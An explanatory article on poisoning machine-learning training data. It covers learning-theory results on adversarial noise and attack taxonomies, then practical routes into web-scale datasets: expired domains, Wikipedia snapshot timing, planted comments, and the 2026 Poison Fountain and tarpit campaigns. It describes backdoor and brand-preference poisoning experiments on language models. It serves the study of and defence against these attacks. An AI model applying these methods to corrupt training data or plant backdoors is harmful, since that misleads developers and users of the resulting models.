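# Data poisoning: why more training data does not guarantee low error when an adversary alters the training distribution

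## Why does more training data normally lower error, and when does it stop doing so?

In data poisoning, an attacker alters the examples a machine-learning model learns from without touching the training program, for instance by planting false records where a developer will collect them. A few bad examples should matter less in a large dataset, but how much protection size gives depends on why large datasets are useful. Statistical learning theory has explained this fairly precisely since the 1970s and 1980s.

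In supervised learning, a training algorithm (the learner) takes labeled examples, such as emails marked "spam" or "not spam", and returns a classifier, a rule that assigns a label to any input. The classifier's training error is the share of the training examples it gets wrong. Its test error is the share of fresh examples it gets wrong, and only test error matters when the classifier is in use. A classifier that memorized its training examples and guessed on all other inputs would have zero training error but might still be useless on new email.

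The theory connects the two errors by assuming that each example is drawn independently from a single distribution, meaning that every possible example has a fixed probability of being drawn, whatever was drawn before. The training set then works like an opinion poll. If a classifier is fixed before anyone looks at the data, its share of mistakes on n examples estimates its true error, and the chance that the estimate is off by t or more is at most 2·exp(−2nt²). *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) derives sample sizes from this bound, known as Hoeffding's inequality. With 1,000 examples, the chance that the estimate is off by five percentage points or more is at most 1.4%. With 10,000 examples, it is below one in 10²¹.

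But a learner picks its classifier after seeing the data. Among many candidates, some will have low error on that data by luck, and the learner will tend to pick those.

### The PAC model and VC dimension

Theorists usually study this problem using the framework of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in his 1984 paper "A Theory of the Learnable" and Servedio (2025) explains plainly in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*. The framework assumes that one classifier in a fixed class, the target, produces the true labels. A learner succeeds if, for every target in the class and every distribution over inputs, it returns a classifier with error at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, when given a large enough sample. The δ allows for an unlucky, unrepresentative sample, and the ε allows for rare inputs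 missing from the sample.

The distribution can be anything, and the learner need not know it. The model's only requirement is that the training and test examples come from the same distribution. Servedio compares a learner tested on a different distribution to an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat in the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest. Diochnos calls the assumption "usually crucial" for rigorous results of this kind.

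The most obvious learner is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which chooses the classifier in the class that makes the fewest mistakes on the training set. ERM is unreliable if the class is so rich that it contains a classifier to fit any dataset. The usual measure of richness is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A class shatters a set of points if it contains a classifier for every possible way of labelling them, and the VC dimension d is the size of the largest set it shatters (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*).

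Suppose a rule labels points on a number line "positive at or above some threshold". A single point can be positive or negative, depending on the threshold, but no threshold makes the left of two points positive and the right one negative, so these rules have VC dimension d = 1. Linear classifiers that compare a weighted sum of nine measurements with a cut-off have d = 10. PAC learning is possible from a finite sample exactly when d is finite, a result from the 1980s that Hanneke (2015) recalls in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*.

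### How fast error falls

How fast error falls depends on whether the class contains a perfect classifier. If it does, the learner can eliminate any candidate that makes a single mistake. A classifier with a true error of 1% classifies 1,000 examples without a mistake with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000, so the learner eliminates bad candidates quickly, and a good learner's error falls in proportion to d/n.

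If no classifier in the class is perfect, a mistake is weak evidence against a classifier, because even the best one makes some. The learner may have to distinguish a classifier with 20% error from one with 21%, for example. On 1,000 examples, each measured error rate fluctuates by about 1.3 percentage points, so the worse classifier can easily appear better. The excess error, which is the learner's error minus the lowest error any classifier in the class can achieve on the distribution, therefore falls only in proportion to √(d/n). Halving it takes four times as much data, compared with twice as much when the class contains a perfect classifier.

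For d = 10 the two rates look like this, with constants and the dependence on δ left out:

| Examples (n) | d/n (a perfect classifier exists) | √(d/n) (none exists) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 3.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.32% |

Excess error can also fall between the two columns. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) constructs a learner whose excess error is of order √(L*·d/n) + d/n, where L* is the error of the best classifier in the class and δ is again left out. This matches a known lower bound. With L* = 1%, d = 10 and n = 10,000, the expression comes to about 0.4%, much nearer the fast rate than the slow one. ERM does slightly worse, and *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* (Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) shows that it loses a factor that grows very slowly as L* approaches zero. The difference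 hardly matters here.

These statements describe how error scales, but they are poor forecasts of actual error. For example, the bound of Mathiasen and colleagues has a leading constant of 200 million. Lower bounds can be more concrete. The ones Hanneke quotes imply that, for a class with d = 10, a learner needs at least 456 examples in the worst case to reach error of at most 1% with 99% confidence, even though a perfect classifier exists.

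Large language models are far from the setting of these theorems, but in practice their loss (a measure of how badly they predict the next piece of text) also falls smoothly and predictably as the training data grow.

### When the training examples come from a different source

An adversary who alters training data breaks the assumption that training and test examples come from the same distribution. The model is judged on examples from the clean distribution but trained on examples from the training distribution, which includes the tampering. If the training examples are still drawn independently, every theorem above still holds, but for the training distribution rather than the clean one. More data therefore brings ERM closer to the best classifier for the training distribution, which may perform poorly on the clean distribution.

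How poor depends on how far apart the two are. The total variation distance, TV for short, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. One such event is "the classifier h gets this example wrong". Its probability under the clean distribution is err_clean(h), and under the training distribution it is err_training(h). These two numbers cannot differ by more than the largest difference over all events, so

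err_clean(h) ≤ err_training(h) + TV.

Nobody observes err_training(h) directly either. The learner sees only the share of mistakes in its sample, which adds a second gap:

err_clean(h) ≤ mistakes in the sample + sampling error + TV.

The sampling error shrinks as n grows, at a rate of about √(d/n) for all classifiers in the class at once. The last term, the mismatch, does not depend on n, so more data does not reduce it. For d = 10 and a TV of 0.05, the two terms are equal at n = 4,000, ignoring constants. Beyond that point, the mismatch accounts for most of the uncertainty.

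The same inequality implies that a learner with unlimited data has an excess error of at most 2·TV on the clean distribution. Let g be the best classifier for the training distribution and h* the best for the clean one. Then err_clean(g) ≤ err_training(g) + TV ≤ err_training(h*) + TV ≤ err_clean(h*) + 2·TV, where the second step holds because g has the lowest error on the training distribution.

Bounds of this shape are common in the study of distribution shift, where the shift is usually not caused by an adversary, as when a model trained in one hospital is used in another. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) describes their usual form as error on the source plus a measure of the shift. A well-known version from 2010, reproduced in *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021), splits the mismatch into one term for the inputs and another for the labelling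 rule. This split is also useful for poisoning, because an attacker may change which kinds of example appear, their labels, or both.

### A coin with replaced tosses

The effect appears even in predicting tosses of a coin that lands heads 45% of the time. A learner sees a record of past tosses and must make the same prediction for every future toss. Predicting tails is the right choice, with an error of 45%. Predicting heads has an error of 55%, an excess of 10 percentage points. ERM here predicts whichever side appears more often in the record.

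An adversary now picks 10% of the recorded tosses at random and replaces each with heads. The other 90% still show heads 45% of the time, so the share of heads in the record tends towards 0.9 × 45% + 10% = 50.5%, which narrowly makes heads the majority instead of tails.

With a small record, this hardly shows. At n = 100 the share of heads fluctuates by about five points from sample to sample, ten times the half point by which heads leads on average. The learner's choice is close to a guess. As the record grows the fluctuation shrinks and the half point remains. The table gives the chance that the learner settles on heads, the wrong answer, if it breaks ties at random:

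| Tosses recorded | Untouched record | Record with 10% replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16% | 54% |
| 1,000 | 0.07% | 62% |
| 10,000 | practically 0% | 84% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 0% | practically 100% |

At a million tosses, the lead of half a point is ten times the typical fluctuation, and by Hoeffding's inequality the learner has less than a one in 10²¹ chance of avoiding the error. Its average excess error is now 10 points, up from 5.4 at n = 100. More data from the altered source is therefore harmful in this case, because random variation in the small sample could lead the learner to avoid the error.

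The total variation distance between the two sources is 50.5% − 45% = 5.5 points. The ceiling is twice that distance, or 11 points, and the adversary achieves 10. A better analysis of the record can't correct the learner's answer, because an honest coin that lands heads 50.5% of the time would produce the same kind of record, and for that coin heads is correct. The learner would need information from outside the tosses to tell the two cases apart.

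The attack worked only because the coin was close to fair. Replacing 10% of tosses with heads changes the majority from tails to heads only if the coin lands heads more than 44.4% of the time. If the coin landed heads 30% of the time, the altered record would have 37% heads, and the learner would still choose tails, with more confidence as the record grew.

### Why random errors do less harm

A learner can tolerate a 10% error rate if the errors fall at random. Suppose a coin lands heads 45% of the time, and a random 10% of tosses are recorded wrongly, heads as tails and tails as heads. The recorded share of heads then tends to 0.9 × 45% + 0.1 × 55% = 46%. Tails keeps its majority, so more data makes the right answer more certain. Even if 40% of the tosses are recorded wrongly in this way, the share of heads tends to 49%, and tails is still the majority.

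Dana Angluin and Philip Laird proposed the general version of this model, random classification noise, in 1988. Each label flips with the same probability η, independently of everything else, and η is below one half. Diochnos derives the central fact in two lines. Suppose a classifier has true error e. It disagrees with a recorded label either because the label is right and the classifier wrong, which has probability (1 − η)·e, or because the label is wrong and the classifier right, which has probability η·(1 − e). The sum is

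observed error = η + (1 − 2η)·e.

Flipping labels makes every classifier's score worse but doesn't change the order of the scores. With 30% of labels flipped, a classifier with 5% true error appears to have 32%, and one with 15% appears to have 36%, so the gap between them shrinks from ten points to four.

That narrower gap means the learner needs more data. For a finite class of N classifiers, one of which is perfect, Angluin and Laird's theorem as Diochnos states it gives a sufficient sample size of 2·ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²), where η is the flip rate or an upper bound on it. With N = 1,000, ε = 10% and δ = 1%, this is about 3,800 examples at a flip rate of 10%, 15,300 at 30%, and 244,000 at 45%. A large enough sample exists for any flip rate below one half. At exactly one half, the textbook chapter *Learning in the Presence of Noise* notes, every label is a fair coin toss, and no amount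 of data or computation helps.

The total variation bound does not predict this. If a perfect classifier exists, flipping 30% of the labels at random moves the training distribution 30 points away from the clean one, far more than the 5.5 points in the coin example. Yet ERM with enough data still finds the right classifier. The distance limits how much harm is possible, but whether harm occurs depends on whether the corruption favours a particular wrong answer, which random flips do not.

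Even corruption with a direction can fail if it hits examples at random and a perfect classifier exists. Diochnos gives a theorem of Robert Sloan's for this case, in which an adversary may set the labels of randomly selected examples, at a rate below one half. ERM still succeeds, with no more data than random flips would require. If the adversary flips every label it can, the result is the same as random noise, and each label it leaves alone counts in favour of the true classifier. The theorem does not cover the coin, because 45% of honest tosses already supported the wrong answer.

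More data may stop lowering error once the adversary can choose which examples to alter, or can replace inputs as well as labels. Kearns and Li's *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* contrasts such errors with Angluin and Laird's milder kind. Diochnos constructs a case in which the adversary changes only labels. The inputs fall into many small groups, and each classifier in the class gives one label to every member of a group, so ERM takes a majority vote within each. An adversary who wants the learner to be wrong on 10% of all inputs selects groups that together make up 10% of the data and flips slightly more than half the labels in each. This changes a little over 5% of the dataset's labels and succeeds even though a perfect classifier exists. With enough data, ERM would recover from random flips at nearly ten times that rate. The attack also needs a minimum sample size before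 it is likely to work. In a small dataset, some of the chosen groups may be missing or have too few examples for the attack to succeed within the allowed number of changes. In a large one, the groups' proportions are more stable, which helps the adversary as well as the learner.

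## What can an adversary change in the training data?

A poisoning attack alters the data a model is trained on. Around 2016, for example, attackers sent millions of emails to try to mislead the learning algorithm behind Gmail's spam filter, so that their later malicious emails would get through. Attackers can also make an already trained model fail by changing only its input, which Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call evasion in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Small changes to images of stop signs have caused classifiers to read them as speed limit signs.

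*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) makes a similar distinction, using the example of a system that learns to detect network intrusions. The paper calls an attack "causative" if it influences the training data and "exploratory" if it only probes the learner for weaknesses. It also distinguishes targeted attacks, which concern one intrusion or a few, from indiscriminate ones, and attacks that let intrusions through from attacks that cause so many errors of every kind that the system becomes unusable and its administrators switch it off. Most later taxonomies of poisoning build on these distinctions.

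### Three aims

Indiscriminate poisoning is meant to raise a model's average error. Vassilev and colleagues describe a 2008 attack in which researchers trained a spam filter on spam containing long runs of words from legitimate emails. The filter learned to associate those words with spam and began blocking legitimate mail. Operators can usually detect this kind of attack because ordinary accuracy figures fall.

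In instance-targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the model to give a wrong answer on one chosen test example, such as classifying a particular piece of ransomware as harmless. Average error hardly changes, so a routine test is unlikely to reveal the attack.

A backdoor is unwanted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. In the first such attack, in 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and relabelled those images as a class of their choice. The trained classifier then assigned that class to any image with the patch. The attacker must also add the trigger to the test input, and Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both training and test data.

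### Powers and knowledge

An adversary may be able to add examples, delete them, replace them or change their labels. Few real attackers can do all four. For instance, someone who submits files to a malware-scanning service chooses the files, but antivirus software assigns the labels.

These powers differ in strength even when the budget is the same. The coin from the previous section lands heads 45% of the time. If an adversary has a budget of 10% of the record, replacing tosses at random with heads brings the share of heads to 50.5%. Deleting only tails brings it to exactly 50%. Replacing only tails with heads brings it to 55%, because every replacement adds a head. If the coin landed heads 41% of the time, the record would still show mostly tails after random replacement, but mostly heads if the adversary could choose which tosses to replace.

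Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, describe all these powers by assigning a weight to each change of one example into another. The adversary's changes may have an average weight of at most 1 per example in the sample. If every change has weight 1/η, the adversary can change a share η of the sample. Forbidden changes have infinite weight. For example, if the adversary can only relabel, any change to an input has infinite weight, and if it can only delete, so does every change except turning an example into a blank.

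Attackers also differ in what they know. Some know the learning algorithm, the model and the data, while others can only query the finished model or craft their examples against a substitute model. Barreno and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm, as is standard in computer security. Theorists usually do the same, since a guarantee against a well-informed attacker also covers a less informed one. However, an attack that requires full knowledge of the system may be impractical.

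### The standard models

Most theorems about poisoning use one of a few models, which specify the adversary's powers, its budget and the order of moves. The oldest is Huber contamination, which the statistician Peter Huber introduced in the 1960s. Leslie Valiant proposed malicious noise in 1985, a year after he introduced the PAC model. *PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002) introduced nasty noise.

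| Model | Who moves first | What the adversary sees | What the adversary may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huber contamination | The adversary, before any sampling | The clean distribution and the learner, but no examples | Choose a distribution Q. Each training example then comes from the clean distribution with probability 1 − η and from Q with probability η |
| Malicious noise | Sampling and tampering alternate, one example at a time | All earlier examples, but no later ones | Replace each example, input and label, with probability η. Chance decides which ones |
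| Nasty noise | Sampling comes first, then the adversary | The whole clean sample, the clean distribution, the true classifier and the learner | Replace examples of its choice. Their number follows a binomial distribution with mean ηn |
| Label-only corruption | Either, depending on the version | The clean distribution only, or the whole sample | Change the labels of a share η, but no inputs |
| Instance-targeted poisoning | The target comes first, then the tampering, then the training | The target test example and its true label, and usually the sample | Make any change within a stated budget. The adversary wins if the trained classifier mislabels the target |

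Instance-targeted poisoning specifies the adversary's aim, so it can be combined with the powers in any of the other rows. In nasty noise, the number of examples the adversary can replace is binomial, a technicality that matches the coin flips of malicious noise. With 1,000 examples and η = 5%, the adversary can replace about 50, give or take seven. Some authors fix the number at 50.

The important difference between malicious and nasty noise is whether the adversary chooses which examples are lost. Suppose 40 of those 1,000 examples concern a rare disease. A nasty adversary can replace all 40 and about ten others. A malicious adversary can't choose which examples to replace, and chance removes only about two of the 40. It can use its 50 or so replacements to insert mislabeled cases of the disease, which would outnumber the 38 or so true ones, but the true cases would still be in the data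 to contradict them.

An adversary who can change only labels is weaker than one who can also replace inputs, which is called nasty noise, and an algorithm that tolerates the first may not tolerate the second. Some algorithms tolerate both. *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gives an efficient method for learning linear classifiers on strings of bits, with the same form of error guarantee in either case.

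### Does it help the adversary to see the sample?

An adaptive adversary can choose its changes after seeing the examples drawn, while an oblivious one must choose them beforehand, as in Huber contamination. The oblivious counterpart of nasty noise can choose any training distribution within total variation distance η of the clean one, and the learner then draws independent examples from it. The previous section's upper bound on excess error with unlimited data assumed this kind of sampling, and it equals 2η here. If the oblivious and adaptive adversaries are equally strong, the bound also applies when the adversary alters a sample that has already been drawn.

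Blanc and Valiant proved that they are, under two conditions. There must be finitely many possible examples, and the learner must be able to collect more data than it uses. It collects m examples, the adversary tampers with them, and the learner trains on n of them picked at random. Consider any yes-or-no test of the result, such as whether the classifier's error is below 10%. The best and worst chances of passing under the adaptive adversary then differ by at most a small tolerance τ from those under the oblivious one. A sufficient m is of order

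n⁴ · (ln k)² / τ⁴,

where k is the number of forms, including the original, that the adversary can give to an example. If it can only flip a binary label, k = 2.

The random selection helps because the adversary doesn't know which examples the learner will use. Even so, the selected examples may not look like a sample from any one shifted distribution. Suppose the coin is fair and the adversary can alter half the record. It can make every toss agree with the majority, so that any two tosses the learner picks are both heads half the time and both tails the other half. Independent tosses of a single coin cannot produce this pattern, because they always match only if the coin always lands on the same side, and then only one of the two pairs can appear. But an oblivious adversary can imitate the pattern by choosing at random between a coin that always lands heads and one that always lands tails.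 Blanc and Valiant show that a random choice among permitted distributions can always imitate the adaptive adversary closely. A learner that copes with each of those distributions also copes with a random choice among them.

They conclude that hiding a dataset from an attacker adds little robustness. This is true in principle, but it requires a large m. With n = 100, k = 2 and τ = 0.1, the expression for m is about 480 billion, leaving out the constant.

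Some increase in the number of draws is unavoidable. Blanc and Valiant give the example of estimating how many different items a source produces when all are equally likely. A learner can do this by counting how often the same item appears twice. With a million items, a few thousand draws contain only a handful of repeats. An adaptive adversary sees the sample and can delete them, while an oblivious adversary must commit in advance, without knowing which items will repeat. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the task takes about a thousand draws against the oblivious adversary and a million against the adaptive one.

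If there are infinitely many possible examples, oblivious and adaptive adversaries may not be equivalent. In *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025) construct a family of distributions that a learner can estimate when an oblivious adversary adds examples, but not when an adaptive adversary does, no matter how large the sample is. They describe the problem as "somewhat contrived".

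The difference is much smaller when the learner only has to decide which of two known distributions produced the data. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, found that, up to a constant factor in the sample size, seeing the sample helps the adversary no more than a slightly larger η would. Being able to remove examples as well as add them helps at most as much as doubling η. But for some pairs of distributions, if a standard test is designed for an η slightly below the true value, its two error rates add up to nearly 1 as the data grow, which is no better than ignoring the data.

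The learner can't solve this problem by measuring η. In *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model*, Chen, Gao and Ren (2015) point out that the poisoned share can't be determined from a sample if nothing is known about the adversary's distribution. They propose a test between two distributions that doesn't require knowing η, provided the distributions are more than 2η apart in total variation distance.

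### When is nasty noise harder than malicious noise?

Nasty noise is at least as hard to learn from as malicious noise, since the adversary can do more. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines how much harder. With unlimited computing time, the error differs by at most a constant factor. For any class with finite VC dimension, ERM achieves an error proportional to η under both types of noise, although the lowest achievable error is about η under malicious noise and 2η under nasty noise. Larger differences can therefore arise only for efficient algorithms, whose running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

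If the learner has to work for every distribution of inputs, efficient algorithms do almost as well under nasty noise as under malicious noise. An efficient learner with error e under malicious noise can be converted into one with error of about e·(1 − η) + η under nasty noise at the same rate η. With η = 5%, an error of 6% becomes about 11%. We can treat the nasty adversary as first removing a share η of the clean distribution and then adding a share η of its own. The remaining clean examples are still correctly labeled. Only their mix of inputs has changed, and the learner can handle that because it works for every distribution. It may be wrong on everything the adversary removed, which adds at most η to the error. The theorem of Blanc and Valiant then extends this argument from shifted distributions to tampering with a finished sample.

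The argument fails if the learner only works for one known distribution of inputs, such as all strings of bits being equally likely. In this setting, Blanc and colleagues prove that for any ratio, say 100, there is a class that an efficient algorithm can learn accurately under malicious noise at some rate η, but that no efficient algorithm can learn to even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at rate η/100. The proof assumes that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to invert) exist, as is standard in cryptography.

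In this construction, some of the examples give the bits of an encoded secret key, with many copies of each bit, and the key determines the labels of the other examples. A malicious adversary can't choose to remove the true copies of a bit. It can add false ones, but then the learner sees both values and can treat that bit as missing. The encoding lets the learner recover the key even with many bits missing. A nasty adversary can replace the true copies, so the learner sees no contradiction. Because the encoded keys contain few ones, the adversary can replace all the ones with zeros by changing only a small share of the examples, which makes every key look the same to the learner.

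Blanc and colleagues acknowledge that the class is artificial, and the gap is modest for many ordinary algorithms. Some learners ignore contradictory examples, meaning that their output doesn't change when the same input is added once with each label. If such a learner tolerates malicious noise at rate η, an efficient learner exists for nasty noise at any rate below η/2. The rate halves because a malicious adversary needs two examples to imitate one nasty replacement, one to cancel the true example and one to add the false one. Under the same cryptographic assumption, the factor of two can't be improved.

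### A share or a count

Huber contamination, malicious noise and nasty noise all define the attacker's budget as a share of the data, which assumes that the number of examples the attacker controls grows with the dataset. At η = 1%, the attacker controls 10,000 examples out of a million and 10 million out of a billion. This assumption is reasonable if, for instance, the attacker runs a fixed proportion of the accounts on a platform from which the developer collects posts. If the attacker can plant only a fixed number of documents, k, then the poisoned share of a dataset of n documents is k/n, which shrinks as the developer collects more clean data.

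In the coin example, a longer record made the wrong answer more likely when the adversary replaced 10% of tosses. If the adversary instead replaces 100 tosses, however long the record is, a longer record makes the wrong answer less likely. At 1,000 tosses, those 100 are still 10% of the record, and the learner is wrong a little over 60% of the time. At 2,000 it is wrong about 2% of the time, and at 10,000 practically never, because the replaced tosses make up only 1% of the record.

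The number of poisoned examples can even grow without doing harm, if it grows slowly enough. Chen and colleagues study how to estimate a smooth probability curve under Huber contamination. For one common degree of smoothness, the squared error is of the order of n^(−2/3) or η², whichever is larger. The poisoned examples do not change this rate while their number stays below about n^(2/3), ignoring constants. That allows 100 poisoned examples in 1,000 (10%) and 10,000 in a million (1%). If the share stays at 10%, the squared error stops improving at around 0.01, however much data the learner collects.

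In both examples, new clean data affect the same predictions as the poisoned data and can outweigh them. Clean data are less certain to outweigh a backdoor, because clean examples rarely contain the trigger and so may do little to counteract the poisoned ones.

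## Can outsiders really alter the data that large models are trained on?

To poison any share or number of training examples, an attacker must first get altered examples into the training set. Large language and image models learn mostly from the public web, where anyone can publish, but most of what people publish there is never used for training.

### From web page to training set

Web text usually enters a training set through a crawl, in which a program follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. Common Crawl, a public archive, releases a new snapshot roughly every month. Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, the dataset behind the open Olmo 3 language models, and all of two other public datasets, FineWeb and DCLM, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026).

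Developers then discard most of the archive. Software extracts each page's main text, dropping menus and other clutter. Simple rules remove pages that are too short, too repetitive or on a block list. According to the models' technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), such rules removed 76% of the pool. Further steps remove near-copies and pages in unwanted languages, and a classifier scores the rest for quality. Developers mix the surviving web text with other sources, such as code and encyclopedias, in proportions they choose.

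An outsider can only change web pages before the crawler collects them. Any later step may remove the planted text, and the proportions in which sources are mixed determine how much the surviving text matters. The same false Wikipedia edit would have affected BERT, an early language model, far more than a model trained on Dolma 3, because Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT but only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3.

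Large image datasets are often distributed as lists of web addresses. LAION-5B, for example, lists five billion addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Whoever controls an address at the time of a download can therefore choose which image that user receives.

### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

Hundreds of papers on poisoning had assumed that the attacker could alter the training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) were the first to demonstrate that this was feasible for web-scale data, in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. They examined ten image datasets of the LAION type. If the owner of a web domain stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and put new images at the old addresses, which the dataset still lists with the old captions.

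An attacker could have spent $1,000 on expired domains and controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. Older datasets were more exposed because more of their domains had expired. But even on the day COYO-700M was released, 0.1% of its images were on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 in total, because collecting the dataset had taken nearly a year, and some domains had expired in that time.

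Carlini and colleagues bought a few of these domains, served no images from them and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that a real attacker could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the total) in a private copy of LAION-400M. A model trained on that copy misclassified a chosen image as the attacker intended in 60% of trials.

Carlini and colleagues checked whether anyone had already carried out such an attack by searching two of the datasets for images that had changed after their domain changed owners. They found no attack, only a domain reseller showing advertisements.

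Their other route was Wikipedia. Editors often revert vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots, which keep any false edit that was live when the page was copied. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could exploit the predictable copying schedule to get false edits into 6.5% of English articles. The estimate ignores account bans and limits on editing, which would lower the figure. Poisoning 6.5% of Wikipedia would have affected about 5% of BERT's training words, but only about 0.004% of the documents in Dolma 3.

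Six of the ten image datasets now come with cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that reveal any change to a file, and the most popular download tool can check them. Checking the hashes stops the attack on expired domains, but it also discards usable images, because even resizing an image changes its hash. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Three large datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes.

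Carlini and colleagues proposed protecting Wikipedia snapshots by copying articles in random order or by holding each snapshot back until moderators had reviewed recent edits. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs the site, acknowledged the weakness. Neither remedy suits Common Crawl, which has no moderators and no trusted original to compare with.

### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia now makes up so little of the training data that an attacker may prefer to reach many ordinary websites. Graf and colleagues studied comment sections, which let outsiders add text to pages they don't own. They worked on saved copies of pages from a Common Crawl snapshot to avoid harming real sites. They replaced real comments with planted ones averaging about 38 words and ran the pages through the filters used for Dolma 3.

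Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies the probabilities that a page has a comment section, that the planted comment appears in the extracted text, and that the page then passes the filters. The table applies their estimates to a million crawled pages and splits the last probability into its three steps.

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Planted comment appears in the extracted text | 71.9% | 24,400 |
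| Page passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The result is 0.13% of crawled pages. Removing duplicate documents made no difference, because the same comment can appear on many pages that otherwise differ.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into a corpus, which was enough for a backdoor in earlier experiments. However, this counts pages without comment sections as failed attempts. By the same estimates, an attacker who posted only where comments exist would need about 6,300 posts to appear.

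Getting the posts to appear may be the harder part. HALFLIFE treats every page with comments as open to the attacker, but in a separate count, Graf and colleagues found that only 23% of such pages accepted posts without an account. Spam filters and moderators would also block some posts, and saved pages don't show how many. The filter estimates come from a single pipeline, and large AI companies may crawl and filter differently.

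The method can also rule out a route for poisoning. Advertisers also place their own content on other people's pages, but Graf and colleagues found no advertiser's text in more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl. The slots are empty until a browser runs the page's code, and Common Crawl's crawler does not run it.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose. In a test of this step, rewriting preserved 65% of planted claims that one brand was better than another, compared with 7% of trigger strings and about 1% of passages of random characters. Rewriting is therefore much more effective against a backdoor with an odd-looking trigger than against an ordinary false claim.

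To test whether planted comments would change a model, Graf and colleagues trained language models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They added short passages favouring one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault, to the training text, then compared the probabilities each model assigned to pairs of otherwise identical statements. Without poison, the largest model assigned the higher probability to the attacker's choice 52.5% of the time. Poisoning 0.001% of its training text, which corresponds to roughly 10,000 comments, raised this to 63.7%, and poisoning 0.1% raised it to 71.5%.

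Most of this effect disappeared after instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Between two and three percentage points remained in the largest model at either dose, and about seven of the original 19 points remained in the smallest model at the higher dose.

### The campaigns of 2026

Some opponents of AI now openly try to poison training data. Poison Fountain, a service launched around the start of 2026, generates text and code with deliberate mistakes, and participating website owners redirect AI crawlers to it. Futurism, citing a source who had spoken to The Register, reported that the project's members worked for major US AI companies. Related tools called tarpits trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages, mainly to waste their time.

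Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured the reach of these tools in *Anti-AI in the Wild*. They read 322 of Poison Fountain's documents and found errors in 68% of them. One document was a fluent baseball report about the Fort Worth Astros, a team that does not exist.

They then searched Common Crawl's snapshots from January to June 2026 for material from web addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit. They found 14 documents from Poison Fountain, 495 from a tarpit called Nepenthes and 55 from a blogger's home-made tarpit. Common Crawl had also stored 4,353 documents from two sites run by the developer of another tarpit, Iocaine, and most of this material was generated text. The true totals may be higher, because Poison Fountain generates new text for every request, so its output on an undisclosed site would be hard to recognise. AI companies also don't publish what their own crawlers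 collect.

To test whether curation would have removed this material, Zhang and colleagues ran samples through reconstructions of three public pipelines for web text. The table shows the share that remained.

| Material | C4 | FineWeb | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 50.8% | 13.0% | 0.1% |
| Unfiltered pages from Common Crawl | 15.3% | 8.7% | 0.2% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 55.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

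The filters check the form of a text, and none of the pipelines tests whether its statements are true. Most of the Poison Fountain text that they rejected failed a rule that most words must contain a letter, and genuine technical documentation failed that rule even more often. For one home-made tarpit, the survival rate under FineWeb ranged from 0% to 92% when only the page format changed.

Poison Fountain's code did even better. A public pipeline for code kept 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. But that pipeline collects code from sites like GitHub, so someone would first have to upload the poisoned code there.

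Zhang and colleagues scanned more than 443 million documents in FineWeb, a released training set, and found one page of tarpit output, which came from Nepenthes. The scan could not have found any output from Poison Fountain, which began after FineWeb's crawls ended.

Nobody has documented an effect of these campaigns on a trained model. Zhang and colleagues did not train one on the material, and 14 documents are very few. Poison Fountain's errors also do not reinforce one another, so, like random label flips, they probably do less harm than a coordinated attack. A campaign that repeated one false claim on many sites would be more worrying, even with the same number of documents.

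### False answers from live search

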